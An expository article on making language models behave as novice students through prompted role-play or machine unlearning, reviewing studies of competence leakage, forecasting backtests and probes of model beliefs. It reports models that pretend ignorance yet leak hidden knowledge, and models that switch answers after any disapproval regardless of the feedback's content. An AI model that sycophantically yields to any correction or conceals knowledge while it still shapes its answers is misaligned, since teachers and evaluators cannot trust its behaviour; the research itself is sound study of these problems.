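# Unlearning as a way to make a language model a novice, and whether its knowledge comes back

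## Simulated novices and why they are wanted

A simulated novice is a computer program that answers questions like a beginner in some subject, makes a beginner's mistakes and, in more ambitious versions, improves when someone teaches it. Researchers in education have built such programs since at least the early 1990s. Most new ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models make poor beginners because they can already do what a beginner would be learning to do, such as write a working Python program.

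Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, proposed changing the model itself through machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. They then tried to teach the material back. Whether the altered model resembles a human beginner and how much of the old knowledge returns both depend on how a language model stores what it has learned.

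### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Training runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction makes the actual next word more probable. The fact that Python counts list positions from zero helps predict much of the text about Python, so training leaves the weights in a state that reproduces it. The fact is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can find a single entry for it and delete it.

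A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, and the conversation so far. It changes which continuations are probable but does not change the model's weights. Instructing a model to act as a student who has never seen a loop therefore does not remove its knowledge of loops.

Fine-tuning does change the weights. A developer takes a finished model and continues its training on a much smaller set of examples. Adjusting every weight in this way takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and the model then computes with

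W + (α/r)BA

where α is a fixed scaling number. Take d = 4,096 and r = 8, the value of r that Song and colleagues used. W then holds about 16.8 million numbers, and B and A together about 65,500. Removing the addition restores the base model, the model as it was before any unlearning. So a novice made with LoRA consists of the whole expert plus a small correction.

### Learning by teaching

In learning by teaching, a student learns a subject by explaining it to someone who knows less. Roscoe and Chi (2008), in *Tutor learning*, studied untrained student tutors who worked from a text on the human eye. The tutors learned most when they checked their own understanding, drew inferences to repair the gaps they found, and went beyond the text. Researchers call this knowledge-building. Mostly, though, the tutors just summarised the text, which is called knowledge-telling. When they did move to knowledge-building,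 the pupil had often prompted it, typically with a question that contained an inference or needed one to answer.

Having a simulated pupil to teach also motivates students. Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009), in *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, found that students put in more effort when preparing a simulated pupil than when learning for themselves. They suggested that students work harder because they feel responsible for the pupil, and that the arrangement spares their egos when the pupil fails.

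*What and How You Explain Matters* (Shahriar and Matsuda, 2023) measured how much a simulated pupil's questions matter. In the study, 33 middle-school students taught the pupil to solve linear equations. When a student told it to divide both sides by 2, for example, it asked why. For 16 of the students, it accepted any answer. For the other 17, it followed up an inadequate answer with up to three more questions, until the student gave an algebraic reason, such as that dividing removes the coefficient and isolates the variable. The students who faced follow-up questions gave an average of 19 such reasons, compared with 4 in the other group. They also scored 75% on the final test, compared with 66%, despite starting slightly behind. Both the effect (d = 0.35) and the trial were small.

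That experiment varied the pupil's questions but kept its way of learning the same in both groups. It supports the claim that a questioning pupil draws out explanation, but not that the pupil must really lack the knowledge. Human experts have long feigned ignorance to make students explain themselves. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, even see some advantage in a pupil with hidden expertise, which can steer the student towards the right answer, whereas two real beginners tend to reinforce each other's misconceptions. The argument is fair, but it holds only while the expertise stays hidden.

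### From hand-built pupils to language models

A teachable agent is software that plays the role of a student. *Chrysalis* (2025), a paper on a system for teaching AI agents, lists Integration-Kid, a 1991 program for learning integration, among the first. The two best known are Betty's Brain and SimStudent.

Betty's Brain teaches science to middle-school students. The student draws a map of concepts joined by labeled arrows, such as an arrow labeled "increases" from burning fossil fuels to carbon dioxide. The program follows these arrows to answer questions and take quizzes. A wrong arrow produces a wrong answer, and the student has to find the arrow that caused it. The program's designers wrote the map language and the reasoning procedure, and the student supplies all the subject knowledge the program can use.

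SimStudent, the pupil in Shahriar and Matsuda's trial, works differently. It attempts an equation one step at a time, and the student teaching it marks each step right or wrong. When it gets stuck, the student demonstrates the step, and the program generalises from the demonstrations to rules of its own. Programmers write the parts from which it builds these rules. *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery* (Li, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes a fixed stock of features the program can detect, such as whether a term has a coefficient, and of operations it can perform, such as adding two numbers. The program's answers cannot contain anything outside that stock.

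Neither agent can leak an expert's knowledge, because it was built without any. But such systems take a lot of work to build. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT*, put a single task at roughly 1,200 to 2,300 lines of Java code, and much of that work has to be repeated for a new topic. Students also converse little with the agents, since they mostly click buttons, fill in blanks or edit a diagram. This may matter for learning. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which students gave shorter and less detailed explanations when they believed their pupil was a computer, even though the pupil's replies were identical.

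With a language model, a few paragraphs of instructions produce a pupil that can converse about almost any school subject, and students can explain in their own words. *Chrysalis* cites a 2025 study by Love and colleagues in which free conversation with a teachable agent worked better than choosing from prepared sentences, though it was slower. But language models also remove the limit on what the pupil knows. Song and colleagues fear that students with an overly competent pupil will stop explaining and checking, and will simply accept its answers.

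Some evidence supports this worry. In *Teach AI How to Code*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked 15 Python beginners to teach binary search to a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to act as a struggling student. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Two thirds of the participants found the chatbot's competence awkward, and one remarked, "He is so much smarter than me." The chatbot made 133 statements explaining the material, while the participants made 61. Of the 546 messages, 244 repeated things already known and 15 built new knowledge. Participants wrote only 3 of those 15. When one participant gave a vague explanation of why the list has to be sorted, the chatbot accepted it and went on to the next question.

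The study had no comparison group with a truly ignorant pupil. The chatbot also rarely asked probing questions, so the results do not show how much of the harm came from surplus knowledge and how much from the lack of questions.

Chen and colleagues had 41 university students watch videos on the eight queens puzzle, in which a program must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Then 20 students solved it by teaching GPT-4, and a comparison group of 21 solved it alone. Teaching improved the students' knowledge and the readability of their code, but did little for their ability to find and fix errors. The researchers thought this was probably because GPT-4 tended to write correct code, which left students little to fix. They had hoped the model would make errors for students to fix, and had left its mistakes uncorrected so that they might pass for a beginner's.

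A simulated pupil may be more useful if it makes mistakes. In preliminary results from an introductory algorithms class, Kucharavy et al. (2025) report an average gain of 0.72 points, on a scale from 1 to 6, among students who correctly diagnosed a model instructed to make mistakes on course material. Those students may have been stronger than their classmates to begin with.

### Other uses for a model that lacks something

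Trainee teachers need pupils to practise on, but real classrooms offer them few hours and a limited range of pupils, and their mistakes there affect real children. Jin and colleagues describe GPTeach, a system by Markel and colleagues that lets a trainee hold office hours for simulated students. A simulated pupil that appears to master a hard concept after one simple hint can do harm, because the trainee learns that simple hints are enough. Yuan and colleagues call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo". They also list testing exam questions as a use of simulated students, but a model that answers every question correctly doesn't help identify which ones are hard.

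The same need arises outside education. Developers who want to measure how well a model forecasts events can avoid waiting years for the outcomes by backtesting, which means giving the model information up to some past date and asking what happened next. But the model may have already read what happened next. *Training cutoffs*, the dates at which models' training text is supposed to end, only partly solve this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that models have some knowledge of events after their stated cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that there are fewer and fewer questions whose answers the models haven't seen. The most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest usable events, and a fair comparison of several models needs events later than all of their cutoffs. If a model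 forgot the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election but kept what anyone could have read in 2023, developers could use that election to test it.

Scientific discovery raises a similar problem. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could have invented, say, Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. Existing models have all read about it, so the researchers used unlearning to suppress recall of the algorithm and then set a programming task that called for it. They did this for 20 well-known algorithms and three models. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms never reappeared in any of the models.

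The meaning of such a result depends on how cleanly the algorithm was removed. If traces of it survive, the model may succeed by remembering the algorithm rather than inventing it, so Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' inventiveness. Damage to the model's general ability would instead make the rate understate inventiveness, since a model that has become worse at programming will fail for reasons unrelated to invention.

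A simulated pupil has to lack a particular piece of knowledge but be otherwise capable. A novice in Python can still read English, do arithmetic and follow an explanation. A small, weak model is unsuitable because it is poor at everything, including learning from its teacher.

There are three ways to make a simulated novice. Prompted role-play, which takes the least computing, instructs the model to behave as someone who knows less. Machine unlearning trains a finished model until the chosen material no longer shows in its behaviour. The cleanest way is to train a new model on text that never contained the material, but Zhao and colleagues ruled this out for their algorithms because it would take too much computing.

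## What it means to hold a novice's knowledge state

Whichever method a developer chooses, they need an exact statement of what the pupil should know, what it should lack and what it should get wrong. Education researchers usually write such statements in terms of knowledge components, which are single teachable units of a subject, such as exception handling in Python. LearnLab's *Knowledge component*, a reference page from a centre for research on learning, also counts misconceptions as components. Components can be implicit too, since a student may follow a rule reliably without being able to state it. A learner's knowledge state is what they can and cannot use at a given time, together with the misconceptions that shape their errors.

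### Four ways to miss the same question

Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested language models on questions about what a short program does. One of them, with the names and messages changed, uses this program:

```
marks = []
if len(marks) > 0 and marks[0] == 100:
    print("perfect start")
else:
    print("carry on")
```

The options are that the program (A) prints "carry on", (B) stops with an IndexError, which Python raises when a list has no item at the requested position, (C) prints "perfect start", or (D) stops with a TypeError, which Python raises for the wrong kind of value. The answer is A. The list is empty, so the condition to the left of `and` is false. Python evaluates the left side first and, if it is false, skips the right side, as Peters (2019) explained on the language's bug tracker. Programmers call this short-circuit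 evaluation. The program never tries to read the missing item, so no error occurs.

Suppose four students miss this question, and their teacher gives each the same hint: "What does Python do once it knows the left side is false?"

One student has never learned about short-circuit evaluation. She guesses, so over many such questions she would pick the right option about a quarter of the time. Her explanations are thin and change from one question to the next. The hint doesn't help her because answering it requires the rule she hasn't learned, so someone has to explain the rule to her.

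Another student learned the rule last year and has forgotten it. He may also guess and score just as badly, but the hint may bring the rule back. The *Research* page of the Bjork Lab, a psychology lab at UCLA, explains such cases with two quantities. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it now. A childhood address has high storage strength but often low retrieval strength, so people who can't recall it still relearn it much faster than they would learn a new address. When a student recovers a rule this quickly, the teacher is only partly responsible.

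A student with a misconception chooses B. She believes that Python always evaluates both sides of `and`, so she reasons that asking for the first item of an empty list must fail. The hint doesn't help her, because she thinks she already knows that Python goes on to the right side. She needs someone to show her that it stops. Her error is also predictable. If x is zero, she will expect `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1` to cause a division error. She will answer `3 > 5 and 2 > 1` correctly, because evaluating both sides doesn't change the result, so that answer won't show her teacher whether she has the misconception.

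The remaining student knows the rule and pretends not to. He can choose B and give the reasoning that goes with the misconception, so a single answer may not expose him. But he still knows the correct answer throughout, and each time he has to decide what a beginner would say, including how a beginner would respond to the hint.

Asking students how sure they are can help to separate ignorance from misconception. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley proposed in 1999 that a wrong answer indicates missing knowledge if the student's confidence is low and a misconception if it is high. A right answer with low confidence is probably a lucky guess. Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues (2010), in *Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions*, checked this against the written explanations of 33 physics students. Raw class averages led to inaccurate conclusions, and the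 method worked only after they statistically converted the scores and confidence ratings. The distinction is worth making because correcting a firm misconception takes different teaching from supplying a missing fact.

Pretended ignorance can be hard to detect. Psychologists test people who may be faking memory loss with a long series of two-option questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores about 50%, while someone who avoids the right answers scores lower. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that roughly 40% of pretenders avoid the right answers, but 45–50% deliberately mix right and wrong ones. When 37 people who used the mixing strategy feigned colour blindness on a standard 100-question test, their total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. The order of their answers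 distinguished them somewhat better, because people trying to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often.

The forced-choice test also works for ordinary factual knowledge. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) had 277 students deny that they attended their own college and then answer questions about it. The test detected them about as well as earlier versions had detected people concealing an event. Language models may feign ignorance differently from people, but a low score is poor evidence of ignorance in them too.

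Feedback gives a more direct test. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, start a simulated student off with a wrong answer that comes from a known misconception. They then give it one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the misconception, misaligned feedback addresses a different but plausible one, and generic feedback only tells the student that the answer is wrong. Someone who really holds the misconception should move to the right answer after targeted feedback and seldom otherwise. Their selective flip score measures the difference:

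SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the simulator switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. If these are 80%, 10% and 20%, the score is 0.65. A simulator that only pretends not to know, and gives the right answer at any sign of disapproval, scores about zero.

This standard is a little strict for real pupils, who may reach the right option by elimination once they hear that theirs is wrong. Still, it favours behaviour that a student teacher would want to see. After unhelpful feedback, Do and colleagues accept a pupil who defends the original reasoning or asks why it fails, and that question gives the student teacher something to explain.

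### The competence paradox and five levels of specification

Most beginners don't know some components and have misconceptions about others. Yuan and colleagues call the difficulty of reproducing this in a language model the "competence paradox", because developers are asking a system trained to be broadly capable to be partly ignorant. In their view, a model cannot "unknow" a method it has absorbed, so its mistakes tend to be superficial departures from expert reasoning, with no stable false belief behind them.

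Yuan and colleagues' remedy begins with an epistemic boundary, a written specification of the concepts, strategies and resources the simulated learner may use at a given moment, and of the gaps and misconceptions that produce its errors. Developers then have to keep the model within the boundary, for example with prompts or with a separate program that controls what it may say. Yuan and colleagues do not list unlearning as a method, and it attempts what they think a model cannot do.

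They set three requirements for a simulated student:

1. Fidelity of error. The pupil applies an assigned misconception wherever it is relevant. One who believes that Python evaluates both sides of `and` should predict the division error as well as the IndexError.
2. Epistemic consistency. The pupil's mistakes and explanations follow from the boundary, and they stay the same across questions with the same structure and over a long conversation.
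3. Boundary of competence. On everything else the pupil performs at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts and without collapsing into random answers.

A simulated pupil can break the last requirement in two ways, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) calls over-competence and under-competence. Over-competence, also called competence leakage, means showing knowledge or reasoning that the pupil's assigned profile rules out. It was the more common fault in the conversations studied. The paper divides it into knowledge leakage, where the pupil uses a fact or method it should lack, and metacognition leakage, where the pupil shows too much awareness of its own thinking, for instance by recognising its assigned misconception as a misconception.

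Yuan and colleagues also want every developer to declare how fully a simulator's knowledge state has been worked out, on a scale of five levels:

- E0, unspecified: the developer defines neither what the pupil knows nor where its errors come from. An instruction to "act like a beginner" belongs here.
- E1, static bounded: the developer names what the pupil doesn't know, and this does not change. GPTeach, the simulator for trainee teachers, is at this level, with student descriptions such as "confused about variable scope".
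- E2, curriculum-indexed: the pupil's state changes by a stated rule, such as a mastery score that rises with practice. Agent4Edu, which generates artificial student records, keeps a score of this kind and also lets memories decay over time.
- E3, misconception-structured: explicit misconceptions or faulty procedures cause the errors. A system called Generative Students lists the components each pupil has mastered, those it doesn't know, and pairs of components it confuses with each other.
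- E4, calibrated or learned: the state and the way it changes come from data on real learners. *StudentSim* (2026) describes work in this direction, in which each simulator learns from one real student's records and then faces a test on records held back from training.

A fixed novice needs at least E1, and to make a beginner's characteristic mistakes it also needs the explicit misconceptions of E3. This is awkward because a system may claim a level only if it also meets the criteria for every lower level from E1 up, and E2 requires a rule for updating the pupil's state. Under a strict reading, a pupil that has firm misconceptions but never learns can't get past E1. Yet Yuan and colleagues put Generative Students at E3 without describing any updating rule. Developers would do better to declare how errors arise separately from whether the state changes, since one doesn't determine the other.

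A teachable novice needs at least E2, the lowest level at which the pupil can change. It needs E3 if the teacher is supposed to find and correct misconceptions. It needs E4 if the pupil's progress is meant to predict a human beginner's, because E4 is the lowest level that ties the pace of learning to real learners. Yuan and colleagues offer this as theory and ran no experiments on it. They concede that the boundaries of a real model's knowledge often fluctuate.

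### Four senses of "fixed"

Song and colleagues want a novice whose level is stable. Stability has four aspects, and a novice can be stable in one but not another.

A pupil is fixed across rewordings if it gives the same kind of answer when only the surface of the question changes. Renaming the list or describing the program in plain English should not reveal knowledge of short-circuit evaluation. A pupil that gets the multiple-choice question wrong but writes code that relies on the rule has implicit knowledge of it.

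The pupil's knowledge state is fixed across turns if it doesn't drift during a conversation. After thirty messages about other parts of Python, the pupil should know as little about short-circuit evaluation as it did at the start.

A pupil that is fixed across sessions should stay the same from one session to the next and also retain what it has learned. Prompted role-play achieves part of this easily, since each new conversation can begin with the same instructions. But a model whose weights have not changed will lose what the pupil learned in an earlier session unless the developer saves that conversation, or a record of it, and supplies it again.

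Finally, a fixed pupil keeps its gaps and misconceptions however well someone teaches it. Some simulators are meant to do this. In Xu and colleagues' scenarios for trainee teachers, the simulated child had to keep its misconceptions throughout the conversation, so they counted learning as a violation. A simulated pupil used to estimate how hard exam questions are should not learn from the exam either.

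A simulated pupil is worth teaching only if its knowledge stays the same across rewordings, turns and sessions but changes when it is taught. An explanation of short-circuit evaluation should improve its grasp of that concept, and perhaps of closely related ones, while leaving its ignorance of exception handling unchanged. Yuan and colleagues warn against abrupt jumps from novice to expert, which they regard as typical of simulators that rely on prompts alone.

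Drift across turns is easy to mistake for learning, because teaching also takes place over turns. If a model playing a pupil answers correctly after ten messages of explanation, it may have learned from the explanation or simply stopped pretending not to know. A comparison conversation of the same length, with irrelevant or mistaken explanations, would help distinguish the two. The misaligned feedback in Do and colleagues' study is a small version of that comparison.

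### How an average can mislead

Developers often report a simulated pupil's level as a single accuracy score for a whole test. A hypothetical pupil might be tested on four knowledge components, with the same number of four-option questions on each. It should be good at list indexing and loops, know nothing about exception handling, and hold the misconception about `and`.

| Knowledge component | Target accuracy | Observed accuracy |
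|---|---|---|
| List indexing | 90% | 50% |
| Loops | 80% | 45% |
| Exception handling | 25% | 60% |
| Short-circuit evaluation | 5% | 45% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The target for exception handling is 25% because a pupil who knows nothing about it will guess. The target for short-circuit evaluation is lower. If every question offers the wrong answer that the misconception predicts, a pupil who holds it will nearly always choose that answer and score lower than by guessing.

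The observed pupil matches its target exactly on average, but its individual components are off by an average of 37.5 percentage points. It knows too much about exception handling, has no firm misconception about `and`, and has trouble with the loops and lists it was supposed to understand. A student who tried to teach it exception handling would find that it already half knew the subject but couldn't follow a simple example containing a loop.

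Even accuracy on each component doesn't show which wrong answers the pupil gives. A pretender who avoids the right option can also score 5% on short-circuit evaluation, but he may spread his answers over B, C and D, whereas a pupil with the misconception would choose B every time.

One way to get the profile right is to keep the language model from deciding whether the student answers correctly. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues give each piece of knowledge its own probability of mastery and use a random draw to determine whether the answer is correct. A language model then writes an explanation to fit the result. Accuracy rose steadily with mastery, from 44.1% to 85.2% across their profiles. The model can't change the score, but its explanation could still draw on knowledge the student is supposed to lack.

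### The argument for unlearning

Unlearning would make such controls unnecessary if it put the model itself into the desired state. Song and colleagues' case for it comes down to five premises:

1. A prompt leaves the knowledge in place, and the knowledge shows.
2. Unlearning removes the knowledge and does not merely conceal it.
3. A model without the knowledge behaves as a novice does.
4. The novice state holds until someone teaches the model.
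5. What returns under teaching is learning, so it measures the teaching.

If all five are true, unlearning produces a model that a student can really teach, and the model's progress shows how well the student taught. Song and colleagues, who tried unlearning on a model's knowledge of Python, would like to assess human students by how much the models they teach improve.

Under the first premise, a prompted model is like the pretender among the four students who missed the Python question. Under the second, an unlearned model is not. Song and colleagues' own wording is less definite about the second premise, because they describe unlearning as a way to "remove or suppress" knowledge, and suppressed knowledge is still in the model.

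Removing knowledge would not by itself make the third premise true. A model that lost its knowledge of exception handling might answer questions about it with nonsense that no beginner would produce, or it might lose its grasp of loops as well. The fourth premise requires the pupil to stay the same across rewordings, turns and sessions.

The fifth depends heavily on the second. If the model is like the student who forgot, a few examples may revive what it once knew, and a poor explanation could produce as much progress as a good one. That would matter a great deal to a student whose grade depended on the pupil's progress, but it might not matter to one who only needs a believable pupil to explain things to. For that purpose, well-hidden knowledge could work as well as none.

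## Pretending not to know

The first premise is that a prompt leaves a model's knowledge in place and that this knowledge shows in its behaviour. The knowledge stays in place because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Researchers have tested whether it shows, using simulated pupils and forecasts of events that had already happened.

Suppose a developer instructs a model to play a pupil who believes that Python always evaluates both sides of `and`. The instruction makes the pupil's mistaken answer more likely. But the teacher's explanations also become part of the prompt, and they make the correct answer more likely, because in the text that models learn from, people who have just heard a clear explanation tend to answer correctly. Companies also train chat models to be correct and helpful, and *StudentSim* attributes the competence paradox partly to these habits, which override the description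 of a less capable pupil.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for a change inside the model. As a language model reads a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model represents the sentence as true or false. They then had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and applied the probe to false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a substance called the aether transmits light waves.

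With a detailed prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character every time the researchers asked about its identity, but the probe's readings changed little. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers written in character didn't change them much either. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 is a typical true one, the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. This matters for unlearning too, because a developer can change a model's weights and what it says without much changing what it represents as true.

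The role did have some effect. False statements that the character would have believed scored as less false than other false statements on the same topics. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a larger effect. When a model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, its internal representation of which statements were factual flipped back and forth as it changed sides. The paper attributes this to role-play rather than to a deeper change in the model's knowledge. That seems right, since lost knowledge would not return at the next turn.

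### Acting like a fifth-grader

The simplest prompt names a type of pupil and lets the model work out how that pupil would answer. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models questions about reading passages. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that such a pupil may not always be right. They then compared the models' answers with those of an unusually large group of real pupils, 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6 who had answered the same questions.

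The children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. The models' scores also varied far less than the children's. Balog and Bakken compared the distributions of scores using a standard measure of difference, on which 0 means identical. The models' distributions differed from the children's by between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing came closer, at 0.518, although it got only 37.8% right. A second group of children differed from the first by 0.006.

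The texts contained the answers, so the models were showing an adult's reading ability rather than outside knowledge. The prompt also didn't state which skills the pupil lacked, which puts it at E0, the lowest level on Yuan and colleagues' scale. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a more precise prompt could do.

### Prompts that list what the pupil has forgotten

More precise prompts can make models much better at pretending not to know the answers to exam questions. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) described each simulated pupil by marking every area of mathematics as 1 if the pupil had retained it and 0 if the pupil had forgotten it. Grade 4 had four areas, such as fractions and measurement, giving 16 possible pupils, and grade 5 had three, giving 8. Models from the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o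 families played each pupil and answered 100 four-option questions per grade.

The researchers define a controllability score for how well the answers fit the profile:

C = (1/K) Σ [kᵢaᵢ + (1 − kᵢ)(1 − aᵢ)]

K is the number of areas, kᵢ is the 1 or 0 for area i, and aᵢ is the share of questions in that area that the model answers correctly. The score is 1 if the pupil gets everything right in the retained areas and everything wrong in the forgotten ones.

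The main results use a related measure, the root-mean-square error, which shows how far the observed accuracies typically are from the profile's ones and zeros. A perfect match gives 0. Prompts that contained only instructions, or only examples of right and wrong answers, gave errors between 0.46 and 0.59. Prompts that combined the two gave errors of 0.08 for grade 4 and 0.12 for grade 5.

Claude's accuracy in forgotten areas fell to 7.6% of its normal level for grade 4 and 16.2% for grade 5. But GPT-4o still got 38% of the fractions questions right when it played fourth-graders who had forgotten fractions.

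However, both measures treat zero correct answers as the ideal for a forgotten area. A pupil who has really forgotten fractions will guess and be right about 25% of the time. If a pupil answers perfectly in two retained areas and guesses in two forgotten ones, the controllability score is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4, or 0.875, and the error is about 0.18. By these measures, this pupil is a worse match than the average pupil that the combined prompts produced.

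The profiles contained no misconceptions, which could otherwise have explained the scores below chance. The prompts told the models to make consistent mistakes, and their scores resemble the below-chance scores of people who fake memory loss. The experiment shows that a good prompt can control which questions a model gets wrong, but not that the model behaves like someone who lacks the skill. It also tested only separate multiple-choice questions, with no teacher for the model to respond to.

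### Leaks in conversation

Xu and colleagues studied conversations that trainee and practising teachers had with simulated children, each of whom had a detailed profile. Raphael, a third-grader, doesn't know how to borrow in subtraction, so in each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, and his answer to 325 − 74 is 351. In one conversation, a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325. Raphael should have said 315, but GPT-5.3-chat, the model playing him, gave the correct answer, 295.

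Human annotators had marked 488 violations of the profiles in 130 transcripts containing 3,339 utterances by simulated children. Four language models sorted the violations by type, and people decided the cases where fewer than three models agreed. Knowledge leakage, as in the apple question, made up 36.5% of the violations in a first-grade addition lesson, 66.9% in Raphael's subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a fifth-grade science lesson. Metacognition leakage, such as Raphael explaining what was wrong with his own method, made up 7.7%, 12.4% and 10.7% in the same three lessons.

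Xu and colleagues conclude that too much competence was the main fault in all three lessons, although it accounted for less than half of the violations in the addition lesson. In that lesson's other violations, the child either failed at something it should have managed or broke some other rule in its profile.

Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts with at least one violation, so their figures can't show how often simulated children reveal knowledge they shouldn't have. There was about one violation for every seven utterances, but the rate across all conversations was probably lower. The selection affects each type's share of the violations less, because conversations without violations wouldn't have changed those shares. It is reasonable to conclude that when a simulated child with this kind of profile departs from it, the cause is often knowledge the child shouldn't have.

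The researchers then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science lessons and re-created them in four ways, to see how often the model would break the profile again. The figures for GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, were:

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The question, with the earlier conversation copied into the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
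| The question, after a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| The question, after a new conversation with similar teacher messages | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In every comparison, the model broke the profile more often after a conversation than when it saw the question alone. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers picked the cases. Every case had already leaked in a conversation, and two of the methods put the model back into that same conversation. The sample excluded questions that would cause a leak on their own but not in conversation. The new conversations are a fairer test because the model gave its own earlier answers in them. The rise was smaller in these conversations, about 8 percentage points for subtraction and 12 for science.

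Even so, developers who test a simulated pupil only with isolated questions may underestimate how much it will reveal of what it is supposed not to know. Teachers also notice problems that a knowledge test would miss. *StudentSim* cites a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

### Misconceptions that give way to any correction

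Raphael was supposed to keep his misconception whatever the teacher said. A pupil used for learning by teaching should give it up, but only for a good reason. Do and colleagues tested seven models for this, using their targeted, misaligned and generic feedback on two sets of mathematics questions. One set contained arithmetic problems built around known errors, and the other contained real multiple-choice questions.

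The models corrected themselves almost regardless of the feedback's content. On the arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after feedback about the wrong misconception and 93% after learning only that its answer was wrong, so its selective flip score was 0.02 out of a possible 1. No model scored above 0.14 on either set. A second prompt that encouraged the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning made little difference.

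The Llama models scored highest, largely because they were less able to find the right answer when told only that theirs was wrong, whereas models that could solve the problem without help did so.

An important objection to this experiment is that the researchers gave each model a wrong answer to start from but not the misconception behind it, and a model can hardly keep to a belief it was never assigned. Do and colleagues partly addressed this with a version in which the model first had to explain its wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that matched the intended misconception, then dropped it as readily as before. The study didn't test an explicit profile like Raphael's, which might have done better.

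Fine-tuning helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues trained two small models on artificial examples in which a pupil changes its answer after targeted feedback and otherwise keeps it, asks a question or expresses confusion. On the arithmetic problems, this raised the selective flip score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B by 0.555 and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.447. On the real exam questions, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090. Training on one set also improved scores on the other. The training did not aim to remove the models' knowledge of arithmetic. A model can apparently learn to respond selectively to teaching while it still knows the answer, so unlearning is less necessary for developers who only need that behaviour.

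### A comparison with real ignorance

These studies compare a model that pretends not to know something with a written profile, or with children, who differ from it in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare the pretending model with one that lacks the knowledge. Forecasting allows this, because a model's training can't include the outcome of an event that happened afterwards.

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 were about events that all the models could have read about in training, and 276 were about events that happened too late for any of them to have done so. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast the earlier events no better than the later ones.

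The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a single question it is

B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

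Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier events than on the later ones. The instruction removed 48% of that difference overall, but 91% in questions about business and only 33% in questions about politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that events with heavy news coverage, such as elections, are harder to suppress because they appear so often in the training data. If so, school subjects may be hard to suppress as well, since many tutorials and textbooks explain topics like lists and loops.

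One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave this a probability of 100% and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did only after its knowledge was supposed to end. When the models wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of their explanations didn't mention later events, but the difference in accuracy remained. So a teacher who finds nothing suspicious in a simulated pupil's explanation can't rule out that hidden knowledge influenced the answer.

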